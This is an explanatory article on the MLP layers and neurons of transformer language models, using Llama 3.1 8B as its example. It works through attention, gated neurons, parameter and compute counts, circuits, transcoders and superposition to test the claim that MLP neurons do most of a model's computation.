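# MLP neurons in transformers and the hypothesis that they do much of the model's computation

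## Attention, MLP layers and neurons: what each part of a transformer does

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all large language models. It takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, at every token, a probability for each token that could come next. The network is a stack of layers with the same two-part design. Attention moves information between positions in the text. The multilayer perceptron (MLP), which many papers call the feed-forward network, then processes each position separately. Each MLP contains thousands of units called neurons, which each produce one number per token.

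Interpretability researchers, who try to explain what happens inside trained networks, often treat the MLP as the place where most of a model's computation happens. That hypothesis combines four different claims, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of how transformers work.

The example here is Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta released in 2024. It is small and old by the standards of late 2026, but anyone can download its weights, and Choi, Huang and colleagues published a description of every neuron in its chat version in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024). *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) gives the 8B model's dimensions.

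| Llama 3.1 8B | |
|---|---|
| Layers | 32 |
| Width of the residual stream | 4,096 |
| Attention heads per layer | 32 |
| Neurons per layer | 14,336 |
| Neurons in all (14,336 × 32) | 458,752 |
| Tokens in the vocabulary | about 128,000 |

### The residual stream and attention

Each token enters the model as a vector of 4,096 numbers, which the model looks up in a table. After that, the vector changes only by addition. The attention part of layer 1 computes a vector of the same length and adds it, then the MLP part adds another, and so on through all 32 layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) named this running sum the residual stream and described it as a communication channel that does no processing itself and that every component reads from and writes to. What a component adds stays in the stream unless a later component cancels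 it by adding its negative.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave this model a grammar test that included the sentence opening "The athlete that the managers like". The next word should be "does", not "do", because the subject is "athlete". At the last position, however, the residual stream starts out as the vector for "like", which contains nothing about an athlete. The MLP processes each position separately, so some attention head has to bring that information over from an earlier position.

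Each part of a layer reads a normalised copy of the stream, while the stream itself keeps its original scale. Llama normalises with RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned constant. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*).

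An attention head works on the normalised vectors, here x_j for position j. It goes through the following steps at the current position i:

1. It multiplies x_i by a matrix to get a short vector, the query. In Llama 3.1 8B this has 128 entries.
2. It multiplies x_j, for position i and every earlier one, by a second matrix to get a key of the same length.
3. It takes the dot product of the query with each key and divides by the square root of 128. The result is one score per position.
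4. It turns the scores into weights with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum. Scores of 3, 0 and 0 become weights of about 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045. These weights are the attention pattern.
5. It multiplies each x_j by a third matrix to get a value, averages the values using the weights, and multiplies the average by a fourth matrix to bring it back to 4,096 entries. This goes into the stream at position i.

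A head whose query at "like" matches the keys of sentence subjects would put most of its weight on "athlete". It could then copy over a direction that stands for "singular". (In Llama 3 the 32 heads of a layer share eight sets of keys and values, which speeds up text generation but does not change the steps.)

Elhage and colleagues stress that an attention head does two separate jobs. Its queries and keys determine where it reads from, and its value and output matrices determine what it copies. If the attention pattern is held fixed, the head's output is a linear function of the vectors it reads, so doubling the inputs doubles the output. The pattern itself is not linear in the residual stream, because computing it involves multiplying queries by keys and exponentiating the results.

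### Neurons, plain and gated

Attention has now added its results to the stream at "like", and the MLP layer reads the sum, again after normalising it. Call the normalised vector x. In the plain form of the MLP, which the first transformers used, neuron i has one reading vector r_i and one writing vector w_i, both as long as the stream. Leaving out constant offsets, which Llama does not have, the formulas are

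a_i = ReLU(r_i · x)

output = a_1 w_1 + a_2 w_2 + … + a_n w_n

where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones by zero. The dot product measures how far x points in the direction r_i. If the answer is positive, the neuron adds that much of w_i to the stream, and otherwise it adds nothing. The vectors r_i and w_i are the same for every text. Only the activation a_i changes from token to token.

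Without the ReLU, the MLP would apply two matrices one after the other, which is equivalent to applying their product. The layer could then compute nothing that a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix could not, no matter how many neurons it had.

Recent models mostly use a gated MLP. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried out several versions, and one of them, SwiGLU, has since become standard in open models: *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2. A gated neuron has two reading vectors, g_i and u_i, and its activation is a product:

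a_i = SiLU(g_i · x) (u_i · x)

output = a_1 w_1 + a_2 w_2 + … + a_n w_n

SiLU(z), also called Swish, equals z/(1 + e^−z). It is close to z for large positive z and close to zero for large negative z, and in between it dips to about −0.28. The factor SiLU(g_i · x) therefore acts as a gate. When g_i · x is well below zero, the neuron's activation is near zero whatever the value of u_i · x. When g_i · x is positive, the activation is u_i · x scaled up or down by this factor.

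Gating adds a third matrix, so Shazeer cut the number of neurons by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048, to keep the comparison with the plain form fair. The error in predicting held-out text (log-perplexity) still fell, from 1.677 with ReLU to 1.636 with SwiGLU. Shazeer offered no explanation, writing "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence." Six years later, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* still described the theoretical reasons as poorly understood.

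In Llama's code, the matrices are named gate_proj, up_proj and down_proj. *Mini-Sequence Transformer* (2024) gives their shapes for the 8B model. gate_proj and up_proj each map 4,096 numbers to 14,336, and they hold the vectors g_i and u_i respectively. down_proj maps the 14,336 numbers back to 4,096 and holds the vectors w_i.

### One neuron with numbers

Suppose the stream has only two dimensions, the first standing for "the next word is a verb" and the second for "the next word is *review*". These meanings come from an example in Gerstner and Schütze (2025), *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*. Suppose also that the neuron has g = (2, 0), u = (0, 1) and w = (0, 1). The verb direction then gates the neuron, which reads from and writes to the *review* direction.

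Let the stream be (3, 3). Its root mean square is 3, so the normalised vector is (1, 1), taking the learned constants as 1. The gate reading is 2 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 2, and SiLU(2) = 1.76. The linear reading is 1. The activation is therefore 1.76, the neuron adds 1.76 × (0, 1) to the stream, and the stream becomes (3, 4.76). The other sign combinations work in the same way:

| Stream before | Gate reading | SiLU of gate | Linear reading | Activation | Stream after |
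|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 2 | 1.76 | 1 | 1.76 | (3, 4.76) |
| (3, −3) | 2 | 1.76 | −1 | −1.76 | (3, −4.76) |
| (−3, 3) | −2 | −0.24 | 1 | −0.24 | (−3, 2.76) |
| (−3, −3) | −2 | −0.24 | −1 | 0.24 | (−3, −2.76) |

The neuron strengthens whatever the residual stream already contains about *review*, for or against, when a verb is likely, and slightly weakens it when a verb is unlikely.

Gerstner and Schütze call this type conditional enrichment, and it is common. In the related model Llama 3.2 3B, about a quarter of all neurons write roughly along a direction that they also read, and more than 80% of those are of this type. Like the toy neuron, most neurons in the 12 models they studied have two reading vectors that are close to perpendicular. One use for this is what they call double checking. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but both are fairly similar to (1, 1),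 so a neuron that reads both can test for one concept in two ways. It then fires strongly and positively in only a quarter of the plane, whereas a neuron with two identical reading vectors would do so in half of it.

The second row of the table has no counterpart in a ReLU neuron, whose activation is never negative. A gated neuron can fire strongly with either sign, and the two signs can correspond to different kinds of text. Choi and colleagues found a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct whose most negative activations occur on text about the Pacific Northwest, while its most positive ones occur on mentions of the East Coast and other eastern places. They therefore wrote a separate description for each sign. Arora and colleagues include the sign in a neuron's name, so L23/N8079− means neuron 8079 in layer 23 when its activation is negative.

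Even the weak activations in the bottom rows can matter. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026), a tool for looking at gated neurons, shows a neuron in the last layer of the open model OLMo-7B whose writing vector is close to the direction for the word "again". Its largest activations, positive or negative, have no obvious connection with that word. The connection is readable when both readings are negative. Their product is then small and positive, and it often appears on tokens such as "once", where "again" is a plausible next word. Tools that record only a neuron's largest activations would have missed this pattern.

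### Activations, outputs and the final prediction

The MLP layer computes two vectors at each token that are easy to mix up. The MLP activations are the 14,336 values a_i, taken before the down projection. The MLP output is the sum of the a_i w_i, a vector of 4,096 numbers that the layer adds to the stream. Each activation belongs to one neuron, while every neuron contributes to every entry of the output. The space of activation vectors is called the activation space and has one axis per neuron. Unlike the axes of the stream, these axes are special (a privileged basis) because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately.

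Papers use the word "neuron" loosely. *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) lists Llama 3.1 8B as having 4,096 neurons per layer, which is the width of the residual stream. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) correctly counts 458,752 neurons in the MLP layers, but also counts the entries of queries, keys and values as neurons, which adds almost 200,000. According to Arora and colleagues, earlier work underrated neurons because it used the MLP outputs when comparing them with other units of analysis. When a paper reports that "neurons" can or cannot do something, it helps to check which vector it used.

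After layer 32, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by a last matrix, the unembedding. This gives one score, or logit, for each of the roughly 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. In the example, the logit of "does" should now be higher than that of "do". Because the final stream is a sum, the logits are too. Ferrando and colleagues write them as one term for the initial token vector, one for each attention head and one for each MLP layer. A researcher can therefore calculate how much a given head or MLP layer contributed to the logit of "does", as long as the scale of the final normalisation stays fixed. This measures only direct effects. A head that copies "singular" into the stream in layer 10 may add almost nothing to the logits itself, but a neuron in layer 25 may depend on it.

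### Ablation, circuits and mixtures of experts

Researchers detect indirect effects by intervening on the model. In an ablation, they replace a component's value with zero, or with its average over many texts, then run the rest of the model as usual and see what changes. Zero is simpler, but it can put the model into a state that never occurs in normal use, which may cause some of the damage. The average avoids part of this problem, and Arora and colleagues use it for their main results.

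A circuit is a small set of components and connections that accounts for one behaviour. Elhage and colleagues found a well-known circuit in small models that have attention but no MLP layers. A head in the first layer copies information about each token to the next position. A head in the second layer, called the induction head, uses that information to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it.

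To test a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it. Suppose the full model's logit for "does" is 4 points higher than its logit for "do", ablating every candidate component reduces the gap to 0, and keeping only the circuit gives a gap of 3. The circuit's faithfulness is then 3/4. Researchers also measure completeness by ablating the circuit and keeping the rest. The result should be near zero, because a large remaining gap means that other components can also perform the task.

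Llama 3.1 8B is a dense model, which means every neuron runs on every token. Many newer models are mixtures of experts. They keep attention unchanged but, in some or all layers, replace the single MLP with several MLPs of the same size or smaller, called experts. A router, which *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) describes as a single linear map, computes a score for each expert from the token's vector. Only the few experts with the highest scores run, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by the router's scores. Some designs also include an expert that runs on every token, which *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) calls a generalist. A mixture of experts can therefore have far more neurons than it uses on any one token. Most neuron-level studies have used dense models, and Gerstner and Schütze note that their tool does not work directly on mixtures of experts.

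### Four claims in one hypothesis

When people say that MLP neurons do most of a transformer's computation, they may mean any of the following:

1. Size: the MLP layers hold most of the parameters and carry out most of the arithmetic operations.
2. Nonlinearity: the MLP layers supply the nonlinear step that the model cannot do without.
3. Storage: the MLP layers store what the model knows.
4. Reasoning: the MLP layers are where the model combines facts and works through intermediate steps.

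According to Elhage and colleagues, MLP layers contain two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. But a large component can do a simple job, just as a telephone directory holds far more data than the procedure for looking up a name in it.

MLP layers are a source of nonlinearity in transformers, but not the only one. Elhage and colleagues could multiply out an attention-only model into separate paths from input to output, and they point out that the activation function prevents this for MLP layers. But softmax and normalisation are also nonlinear, and an attention head multiplies a pattern computed from the residual stream by values computed from the same stream. *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) states that "the non-linear transformations in transformer models occur within the MLP layers", which is wrong if taken literally.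 How much a model could do with only the nonlinearities outside the MLP layers remains an open question.

Papers often treat the claim that MLP layers store knowledge as settled. *Following the Whispers of Values* (2025) cites the MLP's "pivotal role in storing and processing knowledge" as one reason to look there for the neurons it studies. That phrase combines storage with reasoning, but different parts of a model could handle each. A model might store all its facts in MLP weights but answer a two-step question mainly through the order in which attention heads retrieve them. Or the heads' value and output matrices might store some of the facts, while the neurons combine the information they receive.

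Reasoning is the hardest of the four to test. If a researcher ablates the MLP layers and the model can no longer name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model may have lost a step of reasoning or just the fact that Dallas is in Texas.

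## Why interpretability researchers turned to the MLP layers

Of the four claims, those about size and nonlinearity follow largely from the architecture, so researchers can check much of them with arithmetic. Both are also reasons researchers have studied MLP layers. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues argued that nobody could explain large parts of a model's behaviour without understanding its MLP layers, which hold two thirds of its parameters. Many attention heads also use the output of MLP layers, so researchers could understand less than the remaining third of the parameters by studying attention alone.

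### Counting parameters

The figure of two thirds comes from the design of older models such as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. If the residual stream has width d, the query, key, value and output matrices each have d × d entries across all heads of a layer, so attention has 4d² parameters per layer. The plain MLP has 4d neurons, so its two matrices have 4d² entries each, or 8d² together. GPT-3 has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, so about 116 billion of its 175 billion parameters are in MLP layers and 58 billion are in attention. Most of the rest are in the table of token vectors.

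In Llama 3.1 8B the MLP share is higher. The three matrices of its gated MLP have 4,096 × 14,336 entries each, about 176 million per layer in all. The query and output matrices have 16.8 million each, but the key and value matrices only 4.2 million, because the 32 heads share eight sets of keys and values. Attention therefore has 42 million parameters per layer, and the MLP share is 81%. In units of d², the MLP grew from 8 to 10.5 and attention shrank from 4 to 2.5. Without the shared keys and values, the MLP share would be 72%. (Llama also has about a billion parameters in its token tables. Counting those, the MLP layers hold 70% of the model.)

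A mixture-of-experts model has two parameter counts, one for all its parameters and one for those that run on a given token. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied the neurons of one such model, Alibaba's open Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. According to its published configuration, the model has 40 layers and a residual stream 2,048 wide. Each layer has 256 experts of 512 neurons each. The router picks eight of them for each token, and one more expert of the same size always runs. Each expert has 3 × 2,048 × 512 parameters, or about 3.1 million. All the experts together have 32.3 billion parameters, but the nine that run in each layer have a total of 1.1 billion across the 40 layers.

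| | MLP parameters | Attention parameters | MLP share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 116 billion | 58 billion | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.6 billion | 1.3 billion | 81% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, all | 32.3 billion | 1.3 billion | 96% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, active on one token | 1.1 billion | 1.3 billion | 47% |

The MLP layers hold nearly all of this model's parameters and slightly less than half of those used for any given token. The attention figure includes 30 layers that use Gated DeltaNet, a relative of attention that uses less compute by updating a running summary of the text instead of comparing the current token with every earlier one.

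### Counting operations

Each parameter in a matrix is used in one multiplication and one addition per token. A gated MLP with d_mlp neurons has 3·d·d_mlp parameters, so it needs 6·d·d_mlp operations per token. In Llama 3.1 8B, this is 352 million operations per token in each layer, compared with 84 million for the attention matrices.

But attention also does work that involves no parameters. A token that reads from n positions has to compute a score for each of them in every head. The queries of all heads have d entries together, so the dot products take 2nd operations. Averaging the values takes another 2nd. The total of 4nd grows with the length of the text, while the cost of the MLP stays the same. The two are equal when

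4nd = 6·d·d_mlp, which gives n = 1.5·d_mlp

or about 21,500 tokens in Llama 3.1 8B. If the attention matrices count too, attention catches up earlier, at about 16,400 tokens. The MLP layers do 78% of the work for the thousandth token of a text, but only 14% for token 128,000, near the longest context the model supports. These figures are for a single token. Averaged over a whole text, a token reads from only half as many positions as the last one does, so the text has to be about twice as long before the totals match.

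If computation means arithmetic, most of Llama's computation happens in the MLP layers when the input is a short question, but not when it is a long document. The extra operations for a long document are mostly the same comparison repeated over more positions, so it would be odd to conclude that the model reasons in a different place. Operation counts matter a great deal for the cost of running a model, but they are a poor guide to where its reasoning happens.

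### Linear once the pattern is fixed

Another argument concerns nonlinearity. Elhage and colleagues imagine running an attention-only model twice, recording all the attention patterns in the first run and reusing them in the second instead of computing new ones. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the tokens.

To see why, take two layers with one head each, and ignore normalisation. Let A be a head's attention pattern, which mixes positions, and M the product of its value and output matrices, which acts on the vector at each position. The first layer turns the stream x into x + A₁M₁x. The second layer reads that sum, and after it the stream is

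x + A₁M₁x + A₂M₂x + A₂A₁M₂M₁x

Every term is x multiplied by fixed matrices, and more attention layers would only add more terms of the same type. An MLP layer can't be expanded this way, because ReLU applied to a sum is not the sum of the ReLUs. For example, ReLU(3 − 2) is 1, but ReLU(3) + ReLU(−2) is 3. On this view, attention only moves and mixes information, and anything more complicated has to happen in the neurons.

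The weak point of this argument is that it holds the attention pattern fixed, when computing that pattern is the nonlinear part of attention. An MLP also becomes linear if its nonlinear part is fixed. Fixing which ReLU neurons are on reduces the whole layer to a single matrix, and in a gated MLP it is enough to fix each neuron's gate value. MLPs do have finer control, because every neuron has its own gate, whereas an attention head applies one weight to everything it copies from a position, all 128 dimensions of it in Llama.

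In the one small model where Elhage and colleagues could separate the two, the attention patterns they froze mattered more than the last term above, in which one head's output passes through another head. That term did little to improve the predictions of the model, which had two layers and only attention. The heads of the two layers interacted almost entirely through the keys, with an earlier head changing which tokens a later one attended to. The model built its induction heads this way, and the frozen version takes the resulting attention patterns as given.

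Attention patterns in large models can depend on quite abstract properties of the text. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) describe a head in Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic model, that seems to attend to the odd one out in a list. They wrote 185 sentences that listed five cities as belonging to a country when one of them did not. In 98% of cases the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the others. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities point in somewhat similar directions (average cosine similarity 0.17). The head's query and key matrices change this similarity to −0.47, while the similarity for cities elsewhere stays near zero. Earlier layers, presumably including MLP layers, had to supply the information about which city is where, but the comparison took place in the attention scores. Luger and colleagues add that this is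 only part of what the head does, and that its behaviour on ordinary text is harder to sum up.

MLP layers may use less of their nonlinearity than the argument suggests. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) fitted a linear map to each MLP layer of GPT-2 Medium, a small OpenAI model from 2019, and replaced the layer with the map. For 70% of the layers, this raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by less than 3%. For four layers, the model did slightly better with the linear map. But the maps were fitted to layers that had already been trained, so the result does not show that a model could have learned as much without the nonlinearity.

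Other designs keep the MLP nonlinear but drop the activation function. In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, a neuron's activation is the product of two linear functions of the input, (g_i · x)(u_i · x), and the models perform competitively. Attention scores also come from multiplying linear functions of the input. Neurons can even be linear, provided a router selects a few of them for each token. The selection is then the only nonlinear step in the layer, and such layers have outperformed ordinary MLP layers at equal compute. It is therefore hard to treat the activation function as the only thing that lets a model compute with information rather than just move it.

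### Freezing one part to find the plateaus

A different approach is to look for a nonlinear effect in a trained model and then find which part causes it. Researchers have done this with activation plateaus in GPT-2 Large.

They took two prompts that differ only in the last word, such as "The house was big" and "The house was in", and recorded the model's internal vector for that word early in the network. Then they moved from one vector to the other in small steps, put each intermediate vector into the model, and let the remaining layers run. For every step they measured how far the output x was from the two original outputs A and B:

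relative distance = ‖x − A‖ / (‖x − A‖ + ‖x − B‖)

This is 0 at one end and 1 at the other. If the layers in between were linear, it would rise steadily. For some pairs of prompts it nearly did, but for others the output hardly changed at first, then switched quickly to something close to B and hardly changed again. The flat parts are the plateaus, and they get flatter the more layers the vector passes through.

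To find what caused the plateaus, the researchers took one type of layer at a time and fixed its outputs throughout the network at their averages over all the steps. Fixing the attention outputs changed the curves only a little, but fixing the MLP outputs removed the plateaus completely. A version of GPT-2 without LayerNorm still had plateaus, so LayerNorm is not needed to produce them. The MLP layers were also most sensitive to small changes in their input where the output switched.

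This is good evidence that MLP layers can turn a gradual change into something like a decision between two alternatives. It is weaker evidence about attention, because the set-up gives attention little to do. The earlier words were always the same, so their keys and values stayed constant. The heads could shift their weights among these few words, but they never had to find a different fact in the text or follow a different chain of references. Longer prompts, where the change affects which earlier passage is relevant, would test attention more fairly. GPT-2 Large is also an old model with a plain MLP, and switching between two continuations of "The house was" is much simpler than multi-step reasoning.

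### From attention-only models to transcoders

Elhage and colleagues, who later made the MLP central to this field, first studied models with attention alone. They did so partly because attention heads posed problems that earlier work on image models had not dealt with, and studying the heads in isolation allowed a cleaner treatment. They also did so because they had had "much less success in understanding MLP layers so far". They called leaving out the MLP layers a major weakness and thought the clearest way forward was to find neurons they could interpret, though they had found few.

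Six months later, *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), by much the same group, described the failure to understand MLP layers as "a major blocker to further progress". The paper compared a network's parameters to a compiled program and its activations to the program's variables. A line of code makes sense only to someone who knows what its variables stand for. Researchers couldn't multiply out an MLP layer as they had done with attention, so they had to work out what its activations meant.

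Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so they tried to change the architecture. Their activation function multiplies each entry of a vector by its softmax weight:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

The softmax linear unit (SoLU) is an activation function in which large entries suppress small ones, so (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A signal carried by one neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), hardly changes, but one spread evenly over four neurons, such as (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its size. Researchers hoped that training would then give each feature its own neuron. In blinded tests, the share of neurons for which a person could quickly find a clear explanation rose from 35% to 60%, with a smaller gain in the largest models.

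The new function by itself made models perform like ones 30–50% smaller. Adding a LayerNorm after it restored the lost performance, because LayerNorm scales small vectors back up and so lets the model use features spread over many neurons again. This came to worry the group, since the design had made some features easier to read but may have made others harder to find.

Further attempts convinced the group that no architecture of this kind would be enough. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) explains why, using the example of a single neuron that can only be on or off. Suppose four features are equally common, never occur together, and each predict a different next token. If the neuron fires on just one feature, the model predicts that feature's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about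 0.82. If the neuron fires on two features, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires on two features, even though the features never occur together.

They left the model alone instead and trained a sparse autoencoder on its activations. The model had one layer and an MLP of 512 neurons. They chose the MLP because a one-layer model with attention only could already be understood without looking at its hidden activations, and adding a ReLU MLP put an end to that. They called the result "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand". Their reasons for using just one layer were practical:

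- A small model probably has fewer features, so a smaller and cheaper dictionary might find all of them.
- Training it for a very long time costs little, and they thought this might produce cleaner features.
- Nothing comes after the MLP except the final normalisation and the unembedding, so each feature's effect on the logits is nearly linear and easy to calculate.

This list does not include a finding that the MLP does most of a large model's reasoning. Bricken and colleagues also noted that the same method could apply to the residual stream, or to the queries and keys of attention heads.

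In larger models, a sparse autoencoder on MLP activations shows what a layer represents but doesn't give a simple account of how the layer computes it. A feature is typically a combination of many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that tracing a feature through all of them can give circuits too large to handle. They avoid this by replacing the whole MLP layer with a transcoder, which takes the same input and learns to produce the same output with only a few of its own units active at a time. Researchers can then trace connections between the transcoders' units without going through the original neurons.

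In 2026 several groups went back to studying neurons directly. Arora and colleagues reported that circuits made of neurons can be as sparse as those made of autoencoder features. Cammarata, who had helped find some of the first examples of polysemantic neurons in image models, now argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread those neurons and moved to learned features too early. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, list three observations behind that move: neurons fire on unrelated inputs, representations seem to change from layer to layer, and facts seem to be spread over many neurons. They dispute the conclusions that people drew from all three. Researchers on both sides still study the MLP, but they disagree about how to divide it up.

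### Importance or convenience

In 2021 the Anthropic group studied attention, which was easier to study than the MLP layers. The group turned to the harder MLP layers in 2022 and 2023 because no account of a whole model could leave them out. Their importance was a real motive, but only in the sense that they were large and an obstacle to explaining the whole model.

MLP layers have since become easier to study than attention layers, and Luger and colleagues give two reasons. First, a transcoder can have the same architecture as the MLP layer it replaces, which makes it plausible, though they acknowledge not certain, that it works in the same way. Second, each of the transcoder's units reads one direction and writes one direction. An attention head compares two positions using many dimensions at once, and it may do several unrelated jobs. One early head they examined links the two halves of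 a year such as 1776, links the pieces of long words, and helps to measure the width of a line. Nobody has yet found a satisfactory way to break an attention layer into simple parts.

In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trace part of the difficulty with attention to the history of sparse dictionaries. Researchers developed them to find features spread over the neurons of one layer, and it is not obvious how to apply them to something spread over several attention heads. In *Tracing Feature Circuits*, nuppal (2026) needed three kinds of transcoder to replace all of GPT-2, one for the MLP layers, one for attention's queries and keys, and one for its values.

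A common compromise is to replace what attention copies and keep the original attention patterns. In the grammar example from Llama, such a method can show how the model used the information "singular" after it arrived at "like". But it doesn't explain why a head attended to "athlete" and not to "managers", which is the step that decides between "does" and "do". If models do some of their reasoning through which tokens they attend to, circuits drawn this way will attribute too much of it to the MLP layers.

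## What the size of the activation space implies

In Llama 3.1 8B, an MLP layer has three and a half times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. The extra width helps the model, but it adds no information, and the layer's output has no more dimensions than its input.

### From 4,096 numbers to 14,336 and back

The 4,096 entries of the layer's input, the normalised vector x, fully determine its 14,336 activations. The activation vectors that the layer can produce therefore form a set of at most 4,096 dimensions, much as a sheet of paper stays two-dimensional when crumpled up in three-dimensional space.

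Without a nonlinearity, the sheet would be flat and would fit in a 4,096-dimensional subspace. The nonlinearity bends the sheet, so it can extend into many more directions. For example, suppose a layer's input is a single number t, its three neurons have activations a₁ = ReLU(t), a₂ = ReLU(t − 1) and a₃ = ReLU(t − 2), and its down projection computes a₁ − 2a₂ + a₃. (These neurons use constant offsets, which Llama doesn't have.)

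| t | Activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| 2 | (2, 1, 0) | 0 |
| 3 | (3, 2, 1) | 0 |

As t grows, the activation vector moves along a bent line. The line is one-dimensional, but no plane contains it, so it spans all three dimensions. The output, again a single number, rises to 1 and falls back to 0. One ReLU neuron could not produce this bump because its graph has only one bend. More neurons would allow more bumps, but the output would still be one number.

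Many directions in the activation space have no effect on the output. In the example, adding (2, 1, 0) or (1, 0, −1) to the activations changes nothing, so two of the three dimensions have no effect. Llama's down projection matrix has 4,096 rows and 14,336 columns, so its rank is at most 4,096. Its null space, the set of activation changes that leave the output the same, therefore has at least 14,336 − 4,096 = 10,240 dimensions. No other part of the model uses the activations, so changes in these directions never reach the stream. This doesn't make 10,240 neurons redundant, because each neuron has its own writing vector and only certain combinations of neurons cancel out.

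The same arithmetic applies to mixtures of experts. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the 4,608 neurons that run on each token write into a stream of 2,048 dimensions, so at least 2,560 directions in their joint activation space have no effect.

Extra width lets a layer compute more nonlinear functions of the same input, but it doesn't add dimensions to the output. It can also mislead anyone who looks for features in the activations. A random direction in Llama's activation space has, on average, about 71% of its squared length in the down projection's null space, and that part has no effect on the layer's output. A direction could therefore track some property of the text perfectly while the model makes little or no use of it. Multiplying the direction by the down projection shows how much of it reaches the output.

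### Why the neuron axes are special

A rotation and an elementwise nonlinearity give different results depending on which comes first. For example, ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1), so ReLU has no effect on this vector in the rotated axes. Rotating the neurons would therefore change what the layer computes, which makes the neuron axes a privileged basis. Renumbering the neurons doesn't change the layer's output. In a gated MLP, neither does flipping the signs of u_i and w_i together, which flips the sign of the neuron's activation but not of its contribution to the output.

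The architecture singles out no axes in the residual stream. Rotating every vector written to the stream, and adjusting every matrix that reads from it to match, leaves all the dot products and the model's predictions unchanged. This holds with RMSNorm too, because a rotation preserves the root mean square and the learned constants can be folded into the matrices that come next. The MLP output is part of the stream, so it has no special axes either. This probably helps explain why Arora and colleagues found circuits about 100 times smaller in MLP activations than in MLP outputs.

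Training seems to single out some axes in the stream anyway, though only weakly. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) recorded the residual streams of 12 language models on the same 627 sentences (*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*). For each axis of one model, they used some of the sentences to find the best-correlated axis in another model, then measured the correlation on the rest. They repeated this after rotating one of the models at random. If the original axes were arbitrary, the rotation would make no difference.

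The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The gap is small, but it had the same sign in all 12 comparisons. The gap also appeared in comparisons of the models with brain scans of people reading the sentences, and with linguistic features such as grammatical correctness. A rotation optimised for the comparison did much better than the original axes, so most of the shared structure does not line up with single axes.

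The gap was close to zero in untrained models and grew during training. De Varda and colleagues suggest that one cause may be Adam, the usual training algorithm, which scales each weight's update separately and so depends on the choice of coordinates. An axis of the residual stream that gets most of its input from a few MLP neurons might also respond to the same features as those neurons.

A privileged axis is not necessarily interpretable. The nonlinearity encourages features to align with neurons during training, but other pressures can outweigh this, and researchers disagree about how often a neuron has a single meaning. Some direct evidence favours the activations. In *Understanding Concept Representations and their Transformations in Transformer Models*, Kearney (2023) compared directions from several of a transformer's internal spaces and found that the MLP activations represented basic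 linguistic concepts best.

### How many directions fit

If every feature needed a direction perpendicular to all the others, a layer with n dimensions could represent at most n features. The superposition hypothesis is that models represent more than n features by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. A high-dimensional space has room for far more than n such directions.

Two random unit vectors in n dimensions are usually close to perpendicular. The probability that their cosine is larger than ε in either direction is at most 2e^(−nε²/2). A set of N vectors has N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so the probability that any pair overlaps by more than ε is below N²e^(−nε²/2). If this number is no more than 1, at least one set of N vectors has no such pair. Solving for N gives

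N = e^(nε²/4)

| Dimensions | Largest overlap (cosine) | Directions certain to fit |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.1 | 28,000 |
| 4,096 | 0.2 | 6 × 10¹⁷ |
| 14,336 | 0.1 | 4 × 10¹⁵ |

A cosine of 0.1 corresponds to an angle of about 84 degrees. The number of features a layer can hold depends heavily on how much overlap is acceptable, so it makes little sense to quote a single figure. Directions that are nearly perpendicular in activation space may also become much closer together when the down projection maps them into the lower-dimensional residual stream.

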